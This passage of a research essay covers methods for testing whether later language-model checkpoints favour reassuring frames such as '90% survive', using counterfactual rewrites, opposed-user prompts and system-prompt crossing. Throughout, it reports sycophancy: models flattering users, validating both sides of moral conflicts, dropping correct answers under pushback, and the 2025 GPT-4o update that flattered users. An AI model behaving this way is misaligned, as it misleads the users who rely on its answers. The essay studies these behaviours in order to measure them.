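Hand-written sentences are enough for a small test, but real answers can run to several paragraphs. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe a way to make counterfactual rewrites with a language model. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, and the method measures how much one attribute of an answer changes a reward model's score:

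1. Label each answer according to whether it has the attribute, such as positive sentiment.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original state.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the differences over many answers.

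The calculation leaves out the original answer's score because the rewriter, GPT-4o in their experiments, makes changes beyond the intended one. It corrected punctuation, removed stray HTML tags and made the text slightly more formal. These changes could affect the score, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to the styles of particular language models. Both rewrites should contain such changes, so their effects should cancel out.

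In one of the printed examples, the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not matter. The original review began with "Imagine" and contained typing errors such as "yoru". ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored it 0.064. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with "Picture" and scored 0.096, and its second began with "Imagine" again and scored 0.095. Starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 0.032 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but by only 0.001 when the two rewrites are compared. GPT-4o had corrected the typing errors in both rewrites, so the effect of those corrections cancels out in the second comparison.

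In symbols, let W be 1 if answer y has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets W to w, and R the reward. The estimated effect for one answer is:

if W = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first line gives the effect among answers that already had the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect among answers that lacked it. Averaging over all answers gives the overall effect.

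Reber and colleagues prove that these averages are correct in expectation under two assumptions. They divide an answer's other features into Z, which rewriting leaves alone (such as its topic), and ξ, which rewriting may change (such as its punctuation). The first assumption is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

The second is that the incidental features ξ of every rewrite come from the same distribution, regardless of the original text and the direction in which the rewriter changes the attribute. The average of R₂ is then the same for both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

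### Results for length and sentiment

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where the right answer was fairly clear. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores. Making a review longer does not make it more positive, so the true effect should be close to zero. They started with about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were unrelated, then gradually changed the selection until every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

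The naive estimate, which compares the average scores of long and short reviews, grew as the link between length and sentiment became stronger, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. In the selection where 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones were long, a perfect classifier that scored positive reviews 1 and negative ones 0 would produce a naive estimate of 0.5, even though length has no effect on its scores.

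They also measured how helpfulness affected ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 answers. The naive estimate rose as they strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity, but the estimates from single and double rewrites stayed nearly constant, with double rewrites the steadier of the two.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples for length, from answers to general-interest questions, and eight for sentiment, from film reviews. Averaging ArmoRM's scores for these examples gives the following estimates.

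| Attribute | Naive | Single rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Eight examples are far too few to establish either effect, but in these examples the single rewrite gives about nine times RATE's figure for length and about half its figure for sentiment. Relying on one rewrite could therefore exaggerate an effect or hide it. Reber and colleagues also found large differences between single and double rewrites for several attributes in the full data.

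### Adapting the method to framing

A framing study can't simply reuse sentiment rewrites, because they often change the facts. When GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree negative, it changed what the degree was "able to" do into what it was "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. This drop was the largest effect among the ten sentiment examples printed from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. But ArmoRM may have penalised the false statement rather than the negative sentiment.

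*Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* (Ziems, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter rule that a positive version must not contradict the original. This is still too weak for framing, because "The operation could give you more years with your family" doesn't contradict "10% die" but states a different fact.

An investigator could adapt RATE as follows:

1. Choose answers that give a rate with two possible frames, and leave out questions that ask for one particular figure. If the user asks for the death rate, an answer that gives only the survival rate is less direct as well as more favourable.
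2. Tell the rewriter to switch the frame and not to add or remove reassurance, warnings or explanation. Then have it switch the frame back.
3. Check that both versions state the same fact. The outcomes must be opposites, the figures must add up to 100%, and both must refer to the same patients over the same period. A person should also read each pair, as in the equivalence check described earlier.
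4. Compare the length and tone of the two versions. The sentence with the figure should be removed before a classifier scores tone, or the frame will affect the result.
5. Score both versions with the reward model, and show the same pairs to human raters.

It is important to leave out answers that have no frame to switch, because the rewriter may invent something. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, and "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size".

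If the frame appears in only one sentence, the investigator can replace that sentence by hand and avoid the other changes the rewriter tends to make. RATE is more useful when the frame runs through the whole answer.

Showing the pairs to people is essential because a reward model's score does not establish what raters prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five attributes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, though not for framing or general tone. They made the pairs with RATE, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute.

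Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for jargon show why isolating an attribute matters. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Jargon was less popular when the rewrites isolated it. Its apparent appeal in the training data may have come from something that accompanied it, although the researchers note that isolating an attribute may also make it more noticeable.

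A framing study would need more than 100 pairs. With 100, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a 60% preference for the favourable frame would be barely distinguishable from indifference. Raters should also be able to declare a tie, as most raters in that study could, so that they don't have to invent a preference.

### When the errors do not cancel

RATE's second assumption fails if the rewriter adds reassurance only when it makes a frame favourable. Suppose the reward model scores both frames equally but adds 0.3 for a reassuring sentence. The rewriter adds such a sentence when it switches to the survival rate and removes it when it switches to the death rate. Every pair would then differ by 0.3, and the RATE estimate would include all of that difference as an effect of the frame. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this would look like a 57% preference for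 favourable framing.

If the rewriter adds reassurance but never removes it, the error depends on which rate the answer originally gave. An answer that originally gave the death rate gains a reassuring sentence in the first rewrite and keeps it in the second, so the difference is zero. An answer that originally gave the survival rate gains the sentence only in the second rewrite, so the difference is 0.3. A large gap between the two groups therefore suggests this problem, but it would not reveal the previous one, where both groups would give 0.3. The tone check in step 4 can detect both.

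The first assumption fails if the effect of the frame depends on tone. Suppose the favourable frame adds 0.4 to the reward for warm answers and nothing for plain ones. If 20% of the original answers are warm, the average effect is 0.08, but if the rewriter makes every answer warm, the estimate will be 0.4. To avoid this, the investigator can have the rewriter produce all four combinations of frame and tone, measure the effect of the frame within each tone, and weight the results by how common each tone was in the original answers.

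### What preference data show about sentiment and politeness

The direct evidence on raters is mixed and concerns tone rather than framing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that whether raters in HH-RLHF chose an answer had a correlation of about 0.017 with the answer's sentiment and about −0.007 with its politeness markers. Chosen answers expressed joy and love slightly more often than rejected ones, and anger slightly less often.

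Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found much larger differences in votes from Chatbot Arena. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A language model labelled the tone, with instructions to ignore how positive or negative the subject was, so the labels are more useful than an ordinary sentiment score for separating tone from content. But the votes are observational, and the researchers warn that more positive answers may also have been better.

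Some of the disagreement may come from the method of comparison. A correlation across all answers mixes differences between topics with differences between the two answers a rater compared. Suppose half the conversations are about happy subjects and half about sad ones, with baseline sentiment scores of 0.8 and −0.8. In each pair, one answer scores 0.1 above the baseline and the other 0.1 below, and raters choose the more positive answer 60% of the time. The correlation between sentiment and being chosen would be only about 0.025 across all answers. The tiny correlation in HH-RLHF is therefore compatible with a moderate preference within pairs.

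Average results can also hide strong preferences about bad news. If bad news makes up 5% of comparisons and the more hopeful answer wins 70% of those, but raters are indifferent elsewhere, it will win only 51% overall. The tone people want also depends on what they asked for. In the Arena votes, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked a model to "roast" them.

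Reward models can show a similar pattern. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer. The models scored positive words higher when the prompt was about the best thing ever, and negative words higher when it was about the worst. Averaging over both prompts could hide the effect of sentiment on each. One-word answers are very different from statements about survival rates, but a framing study should still report results separately for questions about chances of success and questions about risks.

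*Preference learning in shades of gray* also warns that attributes with little influence alone may matter in combination. Adding toxicity scores to a text-based reward model raised its ROC-AUC from 0.74 to 0.80, although the toxicity of chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily. ROC-AUC measures how well the model separates preferred from rejected answers. Also adding length, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised it to 0.84. The researchers did not add sentiment or politeness, so the warning remains untested for tone.

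How much optimisation amplifies a weak average preference depends on whether the preference is uniform or concentrated in certain topics. Under the idealised formula in the first section, a uniform 51% preference would raise the favourable frame's share from 50% to only 53% at β = 3, and reaching 75% would take a β of about 27. If the preference is instead 70% on bad news and absent elsewhere, the favourable frame's share on bad news would rise from 50% to 93% at β = 3. A framing test of surgery questions would then show a large shift, even though the preference data as a whole showed almost no preference for the favourable frame.

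The reward model may also exaggerate or reverse people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their five attributes had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. If the same happened with framing, optimisation could produce a large favourable shift even though raters slightly preferred the unfavourable frame.

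## Testing the influence of user views and system prompts

A model that has become more sycophantic can appear to have become biased towards favourable frames, because most people who ask about a risk, such as patients awaiting surgery or new restaurant owners, hope for good news. If a later checkpoint fits its answers more closely to users' hopes, it will tell most patients "90% survive" rather than "10% die". A framing test made up of their questions will then show a favourable shift, even if the model would give the death rate just as often to users who hoped to hear it.

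As with length and politeness, if a shift arose because raters rewarded pleasing answers, it would not be evidence that they preferred the favourable frame when content was equal.

### Giving the same fact to users with opposed interests

To separate the two, an investigator can ask about one fact on behalf of users who hope for different frames. Suppose a surveyor checks 1,000 roof tiles on a house and finds 900 undamaged and 100 damaged. A model can report that 90% of the tiles are undamaged or that 10% are damaged. The investigator asks each checkpoint for a one-sentence summary for three users:

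- a seller, who hopes the roof will support the asking price
- a buyer, who hopes the roof will justify a lower offer
- a clerk, who is filing the survey and shows no view

Growing sycophancy shifts the framing toward the user's view, so the favourable frame becomes more common for the seller and less common for the buyer. A general preference for favourable frames makes it more common for all three.

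The idealised formula in the first section gives exact predictions. Let a be the reward an answer earns for using the favourable frame, whoever is asking, and let s be the reward it earns for using the frame the user hopes for. Training then changes the log-odds of the favourable frame by these amounts:

seller: β(a + s)

buyer: β(a − s)

clerk: βa

The table shows how often the later checkpoint uses the favourable frame in three invented cases. In all three, the earlier checkpoint uses it 50% of the time for every user.

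| Cause of the shift | Seller | Buyer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy alone | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| General taste alone | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Equal parts of both | 77% | 50% | 65% |

A test that included only sellers would give 77% in all three cases. Including a few buyers wouldn't help much if the investigator reported only an average. With 80% sellers and 20% buyers, sycophancy alone would still raise the overall rate from 50% to 66%.

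βa is half the sum of the seller's and buyer's changes in log-odds, and βs is half their difference. As a check, the clerk's result should also equal βa. If it doesn't, the model may accommodate sellers more than buyers, or the clerk's prompt may imply a preference.

Sharpening can also widen the gap between users. If the earlier checkpoint already used the favourable frame 60% of the time for sellers and 40% for buyers, squaring all the odds would change these rates to 69% and 31%, even though training had not rewarded pleasing anyone. If the favourable frame becomes more common for all three users, sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, but the investigator still has to consider supervised examples, length and the other causes of a general lean.

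### Writing the three prompts

The prompts should state what each user hopes for, because a role alone can be ambiguous. A buyer, for example, may well hope that the roof is sound because they will soon live under it. Few people hope for a high death rate from surgery, so the opposed users there could be a hospital's press officer and a lawyer suing the hospital. Changing "a person" to "you", as Cho and Koshiyama did, is not enough, because it gives nobody a reason to hope for the worse outcome.

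The prompts should also mention both outcomes equally often, because mentioning an answer can make a model more likely to give it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, added one sentence to multiple-choice questions and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. A sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that B was the answer. A seller who asks "how many tiles are undamaged?" might therefore get the favourable frame because of the word "undamaged".

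A lawyer suing a hospital may need the death rate, so giving it could be helpful rather than flattering. That distinction matters for judging the model's behaviour but not for this test, because in both cases the frame depends on the user. A general preference for favourable frames would not produce that dependence.

The closest published test is in *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image too much. The test presents models with a moral conflict from one side and then from the other. Yao and colleagues report that the 11 models in that study affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because a model can only favour both users by making inconsistent moral judgements. Framing shifts are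 harder to detect because "90% are undamaged" and "10% are damaged" are both true, so neither answer looks wrong unless someone compares them.

### Whether raters and reward models favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried a version of the opposed-interests test on five early chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked each for feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems, first without giving a view, then adding that the user really liked or really disliked the text, or had or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether each piece of feedback was more positive than the neutral version. The assistants praised the same text more when the user said they liked it and less when the user said they disliked it.

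All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but the study did not compare them with earlier checkpoints, so the result does not show when the habit arose. To study raters' preferences, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. When they optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

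In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for agreement varies between data sets. They had a language model score how far each answer validated a claim the user had made. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives. The last column gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the more agreeable answer won.

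| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for the more agreeable answer was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Anyone can vote in Chatbot Arena, whereas Community Alignment recruits people in five countries to study differences in values. Two developers could therefore collect human preferences on the same kind of question and train their models in opposite directions. The comparisons are also unadjusted, so longer or warmer answers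 may explain part of the lead.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

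They then tested whether this gap predicted how sycophancy would change under best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The result is more convincing because they had measured the gap on answers from a different model.

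A framing study could copy this design with 64 answers in each frame, for the seller, the buyer and the clerk. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias towards agreement can favour opposing stances on the same topic, depending on who is asking. A reward model with this bias would score "90% are undamaged" higher for the seller and "10% are damaged" higher for the buyer. If the model favours "90% are undamaged" for all three users, the reward contains a general lean towards favourable framing. The two groups of answers should be counterfactual rewrites, so that they differ only in frame.

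### One label for several behaviours

Some researchers have found sycophancy in base models, while others have found it only after post-training. Yao and colleagues suggest that these findings concern different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, including the SFT and DPO stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one experiment, the prompt contained a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already gave weight to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training often made the effects larger but seldom changed their order. Yao and colleagues looked at ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's claim influenced the model more than a bare mention did. The direction was the same before and after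 post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

In another experiment, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could do this task mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even on questions where both were equally sure at first. This tendency was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was strongest then and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

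These results are evidence against attributing deference to rater preferences alone. Preference training cannot have created the deference to claims that Yao and colleagues found in base models. It also did not introduce the tendency to give way to objections in Tülu 3 or OLMo 2, although it may have strengthened it in OLMo 2. The study's main experiments cover only models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the study measures responses by a single letter rather than a full answer.

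Evidence from inside the models also points to separate behaviours. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. In three chat models, one set of heads carried the user's opinion whenever the user named a preferred answer, regardless of phrasing. A different set was involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?"

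A user can hope for good news, as the seller does, without claiming that the roof is sound or objecting to anything the model has said. Yao and colleagues did include one sentence in which the user says they are "really hoping" for a particular answer, but it concerned which answer was correct, not how to word a known fact. An investigator who wants to attribute a framing shift to sycophancy should therefore measure how each checkpoint responds to users' hopes, because a high score on a test in which users suggest wrong answers or object is weak evidence about framing.

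As in other tests, many of a base model's replies may be unusable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked social sycophancy across every released checkpoint of three open training pipelines. When a language model screened the replies for coherence and relevance, 15–48% of those from base models passed, compared with over 90% of those from most post-trained checkpoints.

### Prompts the investigator may not see

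Like a user's hopes, the system prompt influences the answer from outside the weights, and an investigator can change it by accident. Some open models come with a default system prompt, which the software inserts when the investigator supplies none. If two checkpoints have different defaults, running both "without a system prompt" compares them under different instructions. The investigator should print the full text that reaches each model and supply the same system prompt to both.

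The influence of system prompts is harder to test in consumer chatbots, because the company may hide the prompt and change it without notice. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* compares chatbots' public interfaces with their APIs, which programmers use to send requests, and finds that sycophancy depends on which is used. Comparing results from a public chatbot in March with results from an API in June therefore can't show whether the model's weights changed in between.

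A chatbot may also add notes about the user to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person as a system prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A tester whose account has a stored note about their upcoming surgery may get different frames from a tester with a new account.

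Persona instructions can change behaviour a great deal without any training. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave one model four personas. The most sycophantic persona cleared both sides of the same moral conflict in 998 of 1,591 pairs. It also wrongly changed its answers under pressure most often, while an "objective" persona did so least often. All four were about equally accurate on ordinary questions where the user gave no view.

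Checkpoints also differ in their chat template, the format that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Yao and colleagues ran base models in the chat templates of their post-trained versions, and post-trained models in plain text. The template neither created nor removed the behaviours they studied, but format affected some details. In plain text, the base version of OLMo 2 deferred more to the user than to a professor, but adding the labels "User" and "Assistant" made it defer more to the professor.

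A system prompt can still influence a model's answers after it is removed. A developer can have a model answer questions under a prompt that asks for reassurance, delete the prompt from the records, and train the next checkpoint to imitate the answers. The new checkpoint will then give reassuring answers even with an empty system prompt. The framing shift is real, because the weights have changed, but it reflects the developer's instruction rather than raters' choices. Evidence of this would be in the SFT data and the prompts that produced it.

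### Crossing two checkpoints with two system prompts

Suppose a company releases a new checkpoint and a more reassuring system prompt on the same day. Testing one checkpoint under several prompts shows how much the prompt affects that checkpoint's framing. To find out how much of the framing shift comes from the weights, the investigator has to run both the old and new checkpoints under both the old and new prompts. The table gives invented rates of favourable framing for this example.

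| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 50% | 60% |
| Later checkpoint | 55% | 80% |

Users see the rate rise from 50% to 80%. The four results divide this 30-point shift into three parts:

- Changing only the checkpoint adds 5 points (50% to 55%).
- Changing only the prompt adds 10 points (50% to 60%).
- Changing both adds 15 points more than the two separate effects combined. This is the interaction.

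The effect of training depends on the prompt. It is 5 points under the old prompt and 20 under the new one, so a study should report both figures. The interaction is also present when the effects are measured in odds instead of percentages. The new checkpoint alone multiplies the odds of the favourable frame by 1.22, and the new prompt alone multiplies them by 1.5. If the two worked independently, the rate with both would be 65% rather than 80%.

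An interaction of this kind may mean that the later checkpoint is better at following system prompts. The investigator can test this by adding a third prompt with an instruction to answer bluntly. If the later checkpoint also moves further towards "10% die" under that prompt, it has probably become more responsive to instructions. If it moves further only under the reassurance prompt, a bias towards favourable frames becomes more likely.

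The interaction is harder to measure than a single rate because it combines the random error in four rates. With 1,000 answers in each cell, the interaction's 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the rate in one cell. The opposed-interests test can use the same design. Two checkpoints, two system prompts and three users give 12 combinations, which is still a small experiment if the investigator has access to both sets of weights.

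The effect of a prompt can differ greatly between models. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether research proposals were methodologically sound. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals under a standard prompt and 19.9% under a prompt that told them to reject anything not clearly strong. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o had similar approval rates under the standard prompt, at 98.0% and 94.5%, but the stricter prompt reduced Llama's rate to 60.7% and GPT-4o's to 12.9%. The study compared different models' judgements of proposals, not the framing used by two checkpoints of one model, but it shows why comparing models under one prompt, or prompts on one model, can give a result that does not hold for other prompts or models.

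### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI changed both the reward signals and the system prompt for ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, within days. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

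OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to training that had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

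The system prompt attracted attention because people could read it. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies from before and after OpenAI changed it. The old prompt instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" phrase did not cause the flattery, although the change in wording had suggested it did, as had an OpenAI employee's statement that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. He also added that the new prompt was a stopgap during the rollback. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

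The new prompt reduced the flattery, but this is weak evidence about where the flattery came from, because an instruction to avoid flattery can suppress it whether an earlier prompt or training produced it. Someone who tested ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the update and again on the following Monday morning would have compared two models, each under a different prompt, and might have underestimated what the update did to the weights.

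This is probably the best-known case in which a developer has attributed a change in a model's manner partly to human approval, and it gives the rater explanation some support. In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But they were judging whole answers or whole conversations, and may have liked the warmth, praise or agreement rather than the framing. They were also members of the public reacting to answers in their own chats, not paid raters comparing two answers side by side. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, results for the old and new models under both system prompts, or any measurement of frames.

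## Testing whether greater knowledge or confidence explains the shift

Greater knowledge or confidence could make a later checkpoint use the favourable frame more often than an earlier one. Its answers might contain more facts, be more accurate, or be more consistent. Any of these changes could produce the shift even if raters had no preference for "90% survive", and each needs its own test.

### Stating the fact more often

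Suppose a model gives a survival or death rate in 40% of its answers about surgery at the earlier checkpoint and in 80% at the later one. At both checkpoints, 60% of the answers that give a rate use the favourable frame (survival). Favourable statements then rise from 24% of all answers (0.4 × 0.6) to 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Unfavourable statements also double, from 16% to 32%, so the choice of frame has not changed.

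Scoring only the answers that give a rate solves the problem here, because the score is then 60% at both checkpoints. But it can introduce selection bias if the checkpoints give rates for different questions. In the next example, half the questions are about dangerous operations and half are about routine ones.

| | Dangerous operations | Routine operations |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint gives a rate | 70% | 10% |
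| Later checkpoint gives a rate | 80% | 80% |
| Favourable frame when either gives a rate | 30% | 70% |

Among answers that give a rate, the share using the favourable frame rises from 35% to 50%, although framing does not change within either kind of question. The share rises only because the later checkpoint has started giving rates for routine operations, where both checkpoints usually use the favourable frame.

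Comparing the two checkpoints' answers to the same question removes this error, but not selection among those answers. The earlier checkpoint may have given a rate only in answers that were already turning into warnings, while the later one also gives it in reassuring answers.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

An investigator can avoid most of this selection by putting the facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt could state that 1,000 patients had an operation and that after 30 days 900 were alive and 100 had died, then ask for a one-sentence summary with a percentage. Both checkpoints then have the same information, and nearly every answer should contain a rate. The prompt gives both counts so that the model can't just copy its frame, and half the prompts should list the deaths first.

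The test is worth running both with and without the facts supplied. If the shift appears only when the model has to recall the rate, the likely cause is a change in what it recalls. But summarising a supplied figure is a different task from advising a patient, and a preference for favourable frames might appear only when the model gives advice. A third version, which supplies the counts and then asks the patient's original question, helps separate these explanations.

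Researchers should supply only a few facts, because a model given a long source can choose which facts to leave out, and the selection problem returns. Alessa and colleagues gave their models the full text of each review or interview, and the sentiment still changed in about 22% of summaries.

### Whether the later checkpoint knows more

Post-training may add less knowledge than a model's answers suggest. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares where base and post-trained models store facts. The researchers gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They copied the model's internal activity from the true case into the false one, one position at a time, and recorded where this moved its answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The resulting maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions of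 Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven data sets.

Activity copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added some new representations. The study used simple statements and located knowledge rather than measuring how much there was. Still, if a tuned model gives survival rates more often than its base model, greater readiness to state them is at least as plausible an explanation as greater knowledge.

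Greater reliability can also look like greater knowledge. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of school maths problems on a single attempt, and the finished Think model solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every model tested solved 94–97% of them at least once. An investigator could similarly ask each checkpoint for a survival rate many times and see whether the right figure ever appears. The figures need to be hard to guess, because 16 attempts at a round percentage will often include the right one by luck.

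### When the favourable answer is more accurate

Suppose 90% of patients survive an operation, but the earlier checkpoint's estimate is 40%. It writes "60% die" and the later checkpoint writes "90% survive". The later answer is more favourable and more accurate. Both checkpoints may state whichever is larger, the survival rate or the death rate. If so, the earlier one will also write "90% survive" when the prompt supplies the correct counts.

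Summaries raise a similar problem. The models Alessa and colleagues tested most often changed the sentiment of product reviews from positive to neutral. A later checkpoint that stopped doing this would seem more favourable, when it had only become more faithful to the reviewers. Evaluators therefore need to compare each checkpoint's summaries with the source as well as with the other checkpoint's summaries.

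Accuracy can also confound the preference data. If answers that say "90% survive" have the right figure more often than answers that say "10% die", raters who reward accuracy will tend to choose the favourable frame. But if two answers give the same figure and differ only in framing, accuracy cannot explain the choice between them, because both are equally true.

### What the news-summary study shows about capability

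*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) is the largest comparison of framing across models. It covers 27 systems, ranging from small older models to GPT-4 and Claude, and 15,499 of their summaries of BBC articles. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning it presented the story through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by selective emphasis or evaluative wording. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries, and the researchers used these labels to correct the framing rates for errors in the votes.

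Larger models framed significantly more often than smaller ones (p = 0.0012). But within families such as GPT and T5, larger versions framed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.44 between size and framing rate. Models fine-tuned on human-written summaries from the same data set framed less than their base versions, by about 8 to 19 percentage points (95% interval). Pastorino and Moosavi suggest that training may matter more than size.

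This is weak evidence that capability causes framing, because the large models differed from the small ones in training data and post-training as well as size, and the small models' summaries were often too poor to express an interpretation clearly. The correction also assumes that the jury made the same errors for every system, which may be false if poor summaries were harder to judge. Every system received the article, so a lack of access to the story's facts can't explain the differences.

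The study gives even less evidence that capability causes *favourable* framing, because a summary counted as framed whether it made events look better or worse, and the frames did not have to be logically equivalent to the alternatives. An investigator could test this by reusing the design with models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way, and asking each to describe the same supplied counts in words.

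### How sharpening can look like a framing shift

Sharpening makes a model more consistent without giving it any new facts. One way to do this, used in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), is to raise the probability of every answer to a power greater than 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. When a model chooses between two fixed wordings, this multiplies its log-odds by that power.

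With a power of 4, an item on which the model uses the favourable frame 60% of the time goes to about 84%, because the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. An item at 40% goes to about 16%. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the average stays at 50%. But if three quarters of the items start at 60% and the rest at 40%, the average rises from 55% to 67%, a favourable shift of 12 points, even though the more common frame on each item is the same as before.

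Sharpening of this size is realistic. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) measured how strongly models preferred a true answer to a plausible false one. The standard deviation of the log-odds was 3.9 times as large in instruction-tuned models as in their base versions. Yao and colleagues separated a claim's influence on a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They found that post-training multiplied the lead of the model's preferred option by about two to twenty. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points. Both studies used questions with right answers, so applying these figures to frames is an inference.

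This effect can occur without human raters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o chose A in all 200 trials when it was supposed to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. It switched to B when the researchers swapped the percentages, so it was exaggerating whichever option was more likely rather than favouring A. It could still describe the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the whole distribution at once.

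The same study measured the average distance between the requested distribution and the model's choices, where 0 is a perfect match. In OLMo 2, the distance grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. It also grew in a Mistral model that, according to its developers, was post-trained with SFT but not RLHF.

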